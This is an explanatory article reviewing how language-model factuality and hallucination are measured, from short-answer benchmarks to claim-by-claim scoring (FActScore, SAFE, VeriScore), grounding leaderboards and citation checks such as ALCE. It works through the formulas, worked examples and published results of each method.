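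This is the opposite of the instruction in AA-Omniscience. Epoch AI aims to measure how many facts a model can produce when pressed to answer, while Artificial Analysis aims to measure how well it can distinguish its reliable answers from its unreliable ones. The choice of score hardly matters when no model abstains, because F1 then equals accuracy, the index ranks the models in the same order, and every model that makes a mistake has a hallucination rate of 100%. This makes Epoch AI's new results easier to compare across developers, but they don't measure whether a model will abstain when a user hasn't asked it to guess.

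Epoch AI also suspects that one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, was trained on the test questions, a problem known as contamination. Anyone can download all 1,000 questions and answers, so a developer may accidentally include them in training data. Private questions, such as those in AA-Omniscience and FACTS Parametric, reduce this risk.

### Missing knowledge or failed recall

A wrong answer may mean that the model never learned the fact or that it learned the fact but failed to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, separates the two cases with WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions each.

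To test whether a model has encoded a fact, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the researchers show it the Wikipedia text up to just before the answer. In one task the model completes the sentence, and in the other it answers a question about it. To test whether the model knows the fact, they ask four questions without the text, two direct (where did Oasis play its first gig?) and two reversed (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). The model gives eight responses to each question and passes if more than half of the gradable responses are correct. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either task with the text, and as known only if it passes all four questions without it.

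The researchers ask the four questions with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each fact then falls into one of five profiles:

- **Encoding failure.** The model has neither encoded the fact nor knows it.
- **Recall failure.** It has encoded the fact but doesn't know it, even with thinking.
- **Direct recall.** It has encoded the fact and knows it without thinking.
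- **Recall with thinking.** It has encoded the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- **Inference without encoding.** It hasn't encoded the fact but works it out or guesses it with thinking.

Among the 13 models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Thinking reduced these failures to 11% or 12%, according to *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), Google's own summary of the study. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models had far fewer encoding failures, but recall failures remained common.

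The definitions account for some of this gap. A model needs only one success to count as having encoded a fact, but four to count as knowing it. If it passed each of the four questions 93% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would pass all four for only 75% of the facts. The Wikipedia text may also help it guess the answer, although the researchers tried to exclude answers that are easy to guess.

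Other results are harder to explain this way. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known in models built for it, and only 5% to 15% of those that weren't encoded. If the encoding test mostly rewarded good guesses, it should not predict so well which facts thinking can recover. Models also did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they could pick it from a list. So at least some of the missing answers were in the model, and a low score on a short-question benchmark is weak evidence that a developer needs a larger model or more training data, because letting the model think first may be enough.

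All 2,150 facts come from Wikipedia, which developers probably include in training data. Encoding failures are probably more common for the specialist questions in AA-Omniscience, but nobody has yet run the same analysis on them.

Recall also depends on what else the model is writing. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions, both separately and as parts of a longer request. A model may give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that, but get it wrong in an account of his life. Accuracy varied with a fact's position in the long answer, and one wrong answer made another more likely to follow. Wei and colleagues had left open whether good results on SimpleQA carry over to long answers, and these findings suggest they do only in part.

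## Testing models on long answers, claim by claim

A paragraph can mix true and false claims, while a short answer is usually either right or wrong. In the ChatGPT biographies studied in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A single verdict on a whole biography would hide this mixture. Comparing the biography with a short reference answer wouldn't solve the problem either, because the reference can't list everything that a model might truthfully write about a person.

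Most tests of long answers therefore follow the same five steps. Suppose a model has written a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty.

1. **Extract claims.** A language model splits the text into short statements, such as "His notable film credits include The Game."
2. **Make each claim understandable by itself.** "His" becomes "Lanny Flaherty's", because a search for the original wording could return anyone's films.
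3. **Find evidence.** The evidence comes from a fixed source such as Wikipedia, or from a web search.
4. **Judge each claim.** An LLM judge decides whether the evidence supports it.
5. **Combine the verdicts.** The simplest score is precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports.

Splitting a single sentence hardly improved the verdicts in MiniCheck's tests, but in a long answer it allows partial credit.

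### FActScore

FActScore mostly skips the second step because it checks every claim about a person against that person's Wikipedia article. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT drafted a list of the claims in each biography, annotators corrected the list, and a second group marked each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. This cost $4 per biography. When two annotators labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the system.

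InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which has a search engine, 71.5%. Scores fell sharply for less well-known people, from 80% to 16% for ChatGPT, and claims late in a biography were less accurate than early ones. Judging by the published percentages, irrelevant claims appear to have counted against a system. If they had been excluded, PerplexityAI would have scored about 85%, so much of its apparent inaccuracy came from copying search results that had little to do with the person.

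An automatic version retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each claim is true or false. Min and colleagues report an error of less than two points, but this is the gap between the automatic and human scores for a whole system, so wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. The reported error also comes from using the best variant for each system. One variant came within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but was 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI.

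Researchers still use FActScore, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) provides an open-source version. The main limitation of FActScore is that it measures only precision. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores on a larger set of biographies, although GPT-4's biographies contained 61 facts on average and ChatGPT's contained 37. FActScore also leaves out any prompt that a model declines to answer. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of facts and the abstention rate alongside the score.

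### SAFE and LongFact

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) appeared in 2024 together with LongFact, a set of prompts written by GPT-4. LongFact has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, including chemistry and historical events, according to *IUQ* (2026). Most of the answers can't be checked against a single Wikipedia article, so SAFE searches Google for evidence. Because of this search, a language model first has to replace vague references in each claim. SAFE then drops claims it rates as irrelevant to the question.

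SAFE's extraction instructions came almost unchanged from FActScore, and its developers checked it against human labels only on FActScore's biographies. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, tried it on other kinds of text. In five texts, the relevance step removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. One wrongly removed claim gave the construction date of a castle in Sicily, in an answer about beautiful castles. SAFE also extracted opinions ("I am 1000% better") and trivia ("3.2 is a number").

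### VeriScore

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with identifying details such as time and place. It ignores advice, opinions and fiction. The extracting model reads up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can replace pronouns as it extracts claims. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query, and an LLM judge reads up to ten results.

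Song and colleagues had three people compare the lists of claims that SAFE and VeriScore extracted from 120 texts. The three people preferred VeriScore's list in 93% of 360 judgements. The comparison was somewhat biased towards VeriScore, because the instructions asked for the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce. To save time and money, Song and colleagues also left out SAFE's relevance step, which might have removed some of the bad claims.

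In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested VeriScore's verdicts by having two people label 300 claims without seeing those verdicts. VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84% of the claims. Where the two people agreed with each other, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so a model's true precision is probably somewhat higher than its VeriScore precision.

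*Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 extracting and judging the claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster successor to VeriScore. Developers can test such pipelines on FastFact-Bench, which *ElementCheck* (2026) describes as 400 long answers with human annotations for both the extracted claims and the verdicts. These annotations can show whether a wrong score came from bad extraction or bad judging.

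### How K decides the ranking

A model can get high precision by making a few safe claims. SAFE's developers therefore added a measure of recall, which VeriScore adopted. If a response makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

precision = S / T

recall at K = min(1, S / K)

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

K is the number of supported claims that a response needs for full recall. A response with no supported claims scores 0.

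Take a short, accurate answer with 9 of 10 claims supported, and a longer, looser one with 32 of 40.

| | Precision | Recall at 10 | F1 at 10 | Recall at 40 | F1 at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer (9 of 10) | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.90** | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Long answer (32 of 40) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.80 | **0.80** |

The short answer scores slightly higher than the long answer at K = 10 and much lower at K = 40. It already falls behind at K = 11, where its score drops to 0.86 while the long answer's stays at 0.89.

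When S is at most K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (T + K). One more claim therefore raises the score on average if its chance of support is more than half the current F1, as with SimpleQA's F1. At K = 40, any extra claim with more than an 18% chance of support would raise the short answer's expected score. Once a response has K supported claims, further claims help only if they raise its precision.

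Papers use very different values of K, even for LongFact. *FactAlign* (2024) uses 100, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 64, and Song and colleagues use 32. In results that Bang and colleagues cite, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 is 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku has the highest precision, 92.8%, but its F1 at K = 64 is 73.5.

Song and colleagues set K for each kind of prompt to the median number of claims per response across all the models tested. K is 32 for LongFact but 11 for ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. This adapts K to the task but makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the test. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models could shift F1 at K by more than 0.1 for identical responses. The median also reflects how much models tend to write, which may be more than a user wants to read.

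### Vague and repeated claims

A claim can lose its meaning when a program takes it out of its paragraph. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer about what would happen to the price of gold if nobody wanted gold jewellery. SAFE extracted the claim that the price "could drop by 20-50% or more" but left out the condition, so its verdict applies to a prediction that the model never made.

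Four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to 14 prompts, and found 12.7% of them incomplete. About half of the incomplete claims lacked a condition, and 38% contained an ambiguous reference. In a larger set, Liu and colleagues repaired the incomplete claims by hand and checked them again. The verdict changed for 24.9% of the repaired claims, and far fewer were supported than before, so incomplete claims can make a model look more accurate than it is.

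The researchers' own method, VeriFact, uses three language models to look for incomplete claims and missing connections between claims, then rewrites or adds claims. GPT-4o judged 22.5% of VeriFact's claims incomplete, compared with 56.7% for SAFE and 70.4% for FActScore. SAFE's rate is far above the earlier 12.7% partly because the researchers chose answers in which such problems were common, so these figures are useful only for comparing the methods.

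Some statements lose part of their meaning when split into separate claims. One model wrote that a victory in 1968 "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. Evidence that he won and that he had this reputation wouldn't show that the victory strengthened it.

Splitting too finely, by contrast, counts one fact several times. SAFE split a remark about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If the evidence supports all four, the model gets four points for one sentence. In the earlier example, three such redundant claims would raise the short answer's precision from 0.90 to 0.92 and its F1 at 40 from 0.36 to 0.45. Supported claims that don't address the question also earn credit, and removing them lowered precision by 4 to 15 points in tests by Amatya and colleagues.

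### Missing evidence counted as error

VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if the search results contradict it or are inconclusive. When people judged 320 claims against the search results, they found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Song and colleagues then tried to settle 15 of the inconclusive claims by reading the full web pages and searching further. They confirmed one, found weak evidence against another, considered two others too vague to check, and could not settle the remaining 11.

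This penalizes models for writing about obscure subjects. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a collection of encyclopedia articles written by language models, includes an audit of 20,092 claims. Precision, the share of claims found true, falls from 94% to 56% as the subjects become more obscure, while the share found false stays under 2%. Precision therefore fell mostly because evidence was missing. *LLMPEDIA* also concludes that the model isn't asserting more falsehoods on obscure subjects, but the figures don't establish this, because few web pages could contradict an invented detail about a little-known person.

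The choice of evidence therefore has a large effect on the score. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for most of the models, and the models' ranking changed. Biographies by Llama 3.1 8B had a precision of 35% in their web-based test but only 8% in *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026), which relied mainly on passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Other differences between the two tests, such as the choice of people, may explain part of this gap.

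### Omissions that cost nothing

A text can have perfect precision and still leave out the main point. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that ends with her exclusion from the line of succession and never explains how she became queen. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) points out that an omission can do as much harm as an error. Recall at K doesn't detect such omissions, because it counts supported claims regardless of their importance.

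Liu and colleagues instead compare each answer with a list of reference facts. Their benchmark, FactRBench, has 1,096 prompts. For 447 questions from Reddit, the reference facts come from popular human answers. For the other 649, they come from answers by four language models and were checked against the web. One user asked why English was not the official language of the United States. Llama 3.1 70B replied that the country had no official language but gave no reason. Its answer scored 100% precision but only 34% recall.

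Recall depends on who wrote the reference answers. GPT-4o covered 77% of the facts from language models but only 17% of those from Reddit users. Some of the model-written facts came from GPT-4o's own answers, but this isn't the main reason for the gap, since Mistral-123B, which contributed none, covered 67% of the facts from models and 17% of those from Reddit users. People may mention different facts than models do, so low recall on the Reddit questions doesn't necessarily mean that an answer is incomplete.

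Jafari and colleagues address this by weighting the reference facts. An LLM judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic, and recall is the weight of the facts an answer covers divided by the total weight. The models they tested, all either small or from 2024 and 2025, covered the important facts better than they covered the full list.

### Better prompts and current results

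LongFact has also become too easy, and some of its prompts make no sense. One asks about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494, before the United States existed. For *FACTORY*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models write prompts, kept those on which Llama models had a precision below 60%, and paid people to correct or reject them. This left 10,156 prompts, including a hard set of 421.

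Human annotators then checked 100 sentences from each of six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which were given retrieved passages. Precision was about 90% on LongFact, 75% on FACTORY and 60% on FACTORY's hard set. Part of this drop may come from missing evidence, because selecting prompts with low precision also selects subjects with little available information.

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMUT, a benchmark that directly measures how complete an answer is. It has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. For example, a photo of a plate of jollof rice comes with a question about what the dish is, what goes into it and how to make it. Gemini 3.1 Pro researched each question on the web and drafted a rubric describing what a good answer contains,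 and people then revised the rubric.

Fixed rules convert each rubric into about 15 yes-or-no checks. The rules allow for the many questions that have no single complete list of facts. If seven dishes would be good examples, one check requires at least two of them, and each of the seven also earns a smaller credit. If the question is about a process, each step has its own check, and another check covers the order of the steps.

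An LLM judge marks each check as met, partially met, missing or contradicted. The score is

(met + 0.5 × partial − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partial + missing + 2 × contradicted).

Suppose an answer meets six of GAMUT's checks, partially meets two, misses one and contradicts one. It scores 5/11, or 0.45. If it had left out the contradicted point, it would have scored 7/10. GAMUT calculates this score separately for essential, valuable and background facts, then weights the results at 60%, 30% and 10%.

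The table gives results for six of the 14 models. In the text-only version, the question names the object in the photograph. The last two columns are for the version with photographs.

| Model | With photo | Text only | Checks missing | Checks contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 73.7 | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 59.9 | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 58.5 | 42.0% | 4.5% |
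| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 56.5 | 54.3% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0 | 47.2 | 39.8% | 8.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.3 | 36.5 | 57.9% | 7.6% |

Every model left out far more than it got wrong, which a precision score would not show. The text-only scores measure completeness better, because a model that is shown a photograph and fails to recognize the object loses points for everything that follows. GPT-4o trails GPT-5.4 by eight points with photographs but only two without them. All these models are older than Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, the leaders on AA-Omniscience.

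Gemini 3.1 Pro is both the judge and the highest-scoring model. It doesn't seem to favour its own answers, because the ranking stayed the same and scores were within 1.8 points when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge. But Gemini also drafted the rubrics, and changing the judge doesn't test whether those are biased. If they tend to include facts that Gemini models would mention, this would help explain why Gemini models take the top three places in the text-only version.

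GAMUT also can't replace a precision score. A false statement lowers the GAMUT score only if it contradicts one of the checks, so a model could invent details on other points without lowering its score.

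## Testing whether answers are supported by their sources

VeriScore and similar methods search for their own evidence, so a true claim about an obscure subject can be marked unsupported because the search finds nothing. This problem largely disappears when the source comes with the answer, either because the user supplied a document or the model cited passages it found. The evaluator then only has to compare the answer with that source.

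### The human standard

The "According to P, s" test by Rashkin and colleagues belongs to a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A sentence meets the standard under four conditions:

1. The system provides a passage P along with the sentence.
2. A reader can understand the sentence in its context.
3. With everything the context implies written out, the sentence is a complete statement.
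4. An ordinary reader would agree that the statement is true according to P.

If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, the reply "the band was The Beatles" fails the second condition because nobody has mentioned a band. "Have you heard that album?" fails the third condition because it is a question.

Annotators apply the standard in two stages. They first see only the answer and the conversation, and decide whether they can understand the answer. They then see the source and judge whether it supports the answer. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at first, because readers who have seen it tend to forgive an unclear answer. Five annotators judge each answer, and the majority decides. An answer fails if even one detail is unsupported.

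The published AIS score can be misleading because it covers only the answers that passed the first stage. In a test on 200 conversations, a small T5 model without task-specific training scored 82.6%, but annotators could understand only 43.0% of its answers, so about 36% of all its answers passed both stages.

Some cases remain hard even for trained annotators. Suppose a passage gives the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King* as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the answer says the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy.

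Human checks are also expensive. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) cites a rate of about $15 for an hour's work on some 15 examples. AutoAIS, an automated version of the AIS standard, measures the share of sentences that their citations support, and an NLI model can make this check (*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, 2024).

*Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) tested how well prompted language models and small fine-tuned ones could judge whether a source supports an answer. GPT-4 did best, with an accuracy of about 85% on answers from Microsoft's New Bing. But New Bing ran on GPT-4, so GPT-4 may have been biased towards its own text.

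### FACTS Grounding

The leading test of answers from a supplied document is Google's *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,719 prompts written by people, 859 of them private. Each prompt contains a document, an instruction to rely only on it, and a request that needs a long answer. The documents average 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000. One describes robots that clean skyscraper windows, and the user asks how they work and how they will affect the people who do the job now. The prompts avoid mathematics, creative writing and expert knowledge, so that errors mostly reflect poor use of the document.

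Scoring works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. Three LLM judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) decide whether it addresses the request. The answer is ineligible only if all three say that it doesn't.
3. Each judge decides whether the prompt supports every claim in the answer. A single unsupported claim makes the answer inaccurate, but greetings and opinions need no support.
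4. Each judge's score is the percentage of answers that are both eligible and accurate, and the final score is the average over the judges.

Without the eligibility check, a model could score well with answers that contain almost no information. Asked for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, it could reply that wind is renewable and clean but "has some challenges too". The check lowered scores by 1% to 5% and swapped the top two models. It catches only the worst answers, because all the judges must agree to reject an answer and none is very good at this task, with macro F1 against human labels between 55 and 61.

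Jacovi and colleagues use several judges because models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than other models' answers. The judges also differ in strictness. Before the eligibility check, Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers to the public prompts scored 90.2% with Gemini as judge, 83.6% with Claude and 76.0% with GPT-4o.

Differences in the judges' error rates can explain a gap this large. On a set of 402 answers with human labels, Gemini accepted 56% of the unsupported answers, Claude 45% and GPT-4o 32%. They wrongly rejected 5%, 11% and 17% of the supported ones, respectively. If 80% of a model's answers were supported, these error rates would produce scores of 87% from Gemini, 80% from Claude and 73% from GPT-4o.

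### What changed in version 2

For version 2, Cheng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised the judging instructions. They chose this combination because it agreed best with human ratings of 320 answers. The table compares the old judges and instructions with the new ones. Its counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Version | Unsupported answers caught (of 68) | Supported answers rejected (of 252) | Macro F1 |
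|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 10 | 3 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 20 | 29 | 59.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 19 | 54 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 33 | 42 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 46 | 69 | 65.2 |

The old judges missed most of the unsupported answers. The new ones caught more but also rejected many good answers. Accepting every answer would give a plain accuracy of 79%, higher than either new judge achieved.

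At these error rates, a model would score about 78% if its answers were always supported and 42% if they never were. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the December 2025 results with 74.2%, so it may have had little room left to improve. But OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%, which is below the calculated minimum, so the judges' error rates must vary between models, unless many of o3's answers were ineligible.

Newer models didn't always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, five points below its predecessor, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, compared with 69.6% for GPT-5. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%. The two models used as judges were also tested and came second and third. A preference for their own answers may have helped them, particularly since version 2 has no judge from Anthropic. Scores from versions 1 and 2 are not comparable. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, led version 1 with 83.6%, and scores are probably lower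 now because the judges are stricter.

### Vectara's hallucination leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells software for retrieval-augmented generation, tests language models on summarization. Its reason, given in *Cut the Bull Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, is that a system answering from search results has to read and condense them, so the accuracy of a model's summaries indicates how accurate its answers would be if the search results were good.

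Each model receives instructions to summarize an article in at most a fifth of its length, using only the passage and inferring nothing. HHEM, a metric that Vectara trained for this purpose, then scores the summary from 0 to 1. A model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries that score below 0.5. The leaderboard uses a commercial version of HHEM, so the open version's modest results on FaithBench and other datasets don't apply to it directly.

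A model may decline to summarize an article, and Vectara leaves these refusals out of the hallucination rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 articles are hard, and a model makes errors in 40 of the hard summaries and 10 of the others. Its hallucination rate is 5%, but would fall to 1.1% if it refused all the hard articles. Vectara therefore also publishes an answer rate, which would be 90% in that case, and its chart of the 25 best models includes only those with an answer rate of at least 95%. FACTS Grounding instead counts an answer that avoids the request as inaccurate.

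The original leaderboard used 1,000 articles. As models improved, their scores clustered near the top, so Vectara replaced the articles with a private set of more than 7,700. The new articles cover ten fields, including law, medicine and finance, and run up to 32,000 tokens. About half are technically complex, such as a manual on how a processor's pins control its start-up. Hallucination rates rose on the new set and were higher for long and complex articles.

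When the new version appeared, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. It did better than several of the strongest reasoning models of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, which had just come out, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. The task may favour plain summarizers, because models are told not to make inferences and a summary that copies sentences from the article is unlikely to contain errors. The rate also doesn't measure whether a summary includes the main points. These results don't show that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gives more reliable answers in general.

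Tamber and colleagues, some of whom worked at Vectara, built a second leaderboard with FaithJudge, the judge that is given human-annotated examples from the same articles. The leaderboard covers answers to questions as well as summaries. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.94% for GPT-4.1, 15.85% for GPT-4o and 16.05% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All the published rates are consistent with a test of 511 responses, which would put the top two models two responses apart.

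### Scoring citations with ALCE

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that automatically checks whether each sentence in a model's answer has enough support from its citations and whether each citation contributes to that support. It takes 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: ASQA (ambiguous factual questions), QAMPARI (questions whose answer is a list) and ELI5 (how and why questions from Reddit). The system being tested searches a collection of 100-word passages, from Wikipedia or the wider web, and writes an answer with up to three citations per sentence.

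ALCE computes two scores with the NLI model that Google released under the name TRUE:

- **Citation recall** is scored per sentence. A sentence gets 1 if it has at least one citation and all its cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise it gets 0.
- **Citation precision** is scored per citation. A citation gets 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". It is irrelevant if its passage doesn't entail the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations still entail it without that passage.

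Both scores are averages over the answer. The table works through an invented answer about American independence, with three sentences and four citations.

| Sentence | Cited passages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress voted for independence on July 2, 1776. | A gives the vote and the full date; B gives the vote and only the year | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| The Treaty of Paris ended the war in 1783. | C states this | 1 | C: 1 |
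| Benjamin Franklin and John Adams signed the treaty. | D names only Franklin | 0 | D: 0 |

Citation recall is 2/3, or 0.67, and citation precision is 2/4, or 0.50. The last sentence is true, but it fails because passage D doesn't mention Adams.

Passage B gets no credit because it doesn't entail the full date and passage A is sufficient without it. If A had given only the day and month and B only the year, both would have counted, because the sentence would need both. A person would probably say that B partially supports the sentence. Gao and colleagues gave credit for partial support in their human evaluation, which would make precision 0.75 here, and they acknowledge that ALCE's precision can be too low for this reason.

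The definition of citation precision can change how models rank. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same answers with ALCE's definition and a revised one. Under the revised definition, GPT-3.5 Turbo's precision rose from 39.5% to 72.3%, moving it from last to fourth of seven models, while Llama 2 7B fell from first to sixth. Recall changed by only 1.4 to 4.6 points.

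In the human evaluation of ALCE, people and the NLI model agreed on 85.1% of the citation recall judgements and 77.6% of the citation precision judgements. Their average scores were closer than their individual judgements. For ChatGPT on ASQA, citation recall was 74.7% in the human evaluation and 75.3% in ALCE's automatic evaluation.

ALCE's automatic score for citation recall became less accurate when it was used to select answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic score. On ASQA, this raised the automatic score by 8.6 points but the human score by only 4.6, because selection favoured some answers that the NLI model wrongly accepted.

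A system can also get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it. ALCE guards against this by measuring fluency and correctness separately. A copied passage gets a lower fluency score because it is much longer than a normal answer, and copying just the first two sentences lowers the correctness score because it leaves out too many expected facts.

The table gives some of the results. For ASQA, correctness is the share of the expected short answers that appear in the generated text. For ELI5, it is the share of reference claims that the generated text entails.

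| System | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation recall | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 5 passages | 40.4 | 73.6 | 12.0 | 51.1 |
| ChatGPT, best of 4 answers | 40.2 | 84.8 | 11.4 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4, 20 passages | 44.4 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 48.5 |
| ChatGPT, no passages, citations added afterwards | 38.3 | 26.7 | 18.6 | 15.5 |

About half of the sentences that ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote on ELI5 were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Both models date from 2023, so these figures don't show how well current systems cite. Citation quality is also largely separate from correctness. Choosing the best of four answers improved the citations but didn't make the answers more correct, and on ELI5, ChatGPT was more correct when given no passages than when given five. Gao and colleagues found that irrelevant passages easily distracted the models.

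### How reliable the citation checkers are

Li and colleagues tested the checkers themselves with AttributionBench, which combines claims and their cited evidence from seven datasets, including answers from commercial search engines. They reduced the human labels to "attributable" and "not attributable". Both labels are equally common, so guessing gives a score of about 50%. The benchmark has 13,322 training examples from four of the datasets. One test set has 1,610 claims from the same four datasets, and the other has 1,686 claims from the remaining three. The table gives macro F1.

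| Checker | ExpertQA | Search engines (Stanford-GenSearch) | AttributedQA | LFQA | Average of these four | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model released as TRUE | 54.5 | 68.5 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 72.2 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 59.2 | 71.7 | 82.2 | 80.2 | 73.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 61.1 | 82.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 77.7 | 81.9 |
| FLAN-T5 (11 billion), fine-tuned | 61.8 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 86.9 | 78.5 | 81.1 |

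ALCE's NLI model did about as well as GPT-4, but it made different kinds of mistakes on different data. On LFQA, it rejected 30 of the 84 supported claims and accepted only two of the 84 unsupported ones. On the search-engine answers, it rejected 92 of the 300 supported claims and accepted 97 of the 300 unsupported ones. Its score for a search engine may be too high or too low, depending on how many of the engine's claims are really supported. If 90% were, an NLI model with these error rates would give the engine a score of about 66%.

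Fine-tuning helped most on LFQA, where it raised scores by an average of 15.6 points, and on the search-engine answers, where it added 12.4. It added only 6.4 points on ExpertQA and 2.1 on AttributedQA. ExpertQA was also the hardest part of LLM-AggreFact.

Li and colleagues then read more than 300 of GPT-3.5's mistakes. In about two-thirds, the model had overlooked a detail or failed to draw an inference that a person would make. Another 26.8% arose because the annotators had seen the whole web page, while the model received only an excerpt copied from it. In such cases a checker can judge the excerpt correctly and still be marked wrong, so the scores probably understate how well checkers judge the text they receive.

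Giving GPT-3.5 the question and the full response along with the claim didn't improve its verdicts, and sometimes made them worse. This is surprising, because people need the context to interpret a sentence such as "he was 25 years old".

### Search agents graded on their answers

Some tests of search agents don't check citations. FACTS Search, another part of the suite by Cheng and colleagues, has 1,884 questions that usually require several searches. Some replace a name with a description, so a question about John Lennon's birthplace becomes one about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. All models use the same search engine, and an LLM judge compares the final answer with a reference answer.

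Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of the questions correctly and about 12% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Claude 4.5 Opus answered fewer correctly, 73.2%, but only about 10% wrongly, because it abstained more often. GPT-5 answered 77.7% correctly and about 13% wrongly.

These error rates don't measure how often an agent's sources support its statements. An agent can give the right answer but cite a page that doesn't contain it, or repeat a mistake from a page that it cites accurately. Many statements in a long research report also have no reference answer, so each citation needs a check like ALCE's.

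### Supporting citations and sources the model relied on

A citation can support a sentence even if the model didn't use the cited passage to write it. The AIS standard allows this, because the system only has to provide the passage along with the sentence.

In one ALCE test, ChatGPT wrote its answers from memory, and a search program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. On ASQA, 26.7% of the sentences counted as fully supported, as did 15.5% on ELI5. ChatGPT can't have relied on these passages, although it may have learned the same facts from Wikipedia during training. These citations receive the same credit in ALCE as any others.

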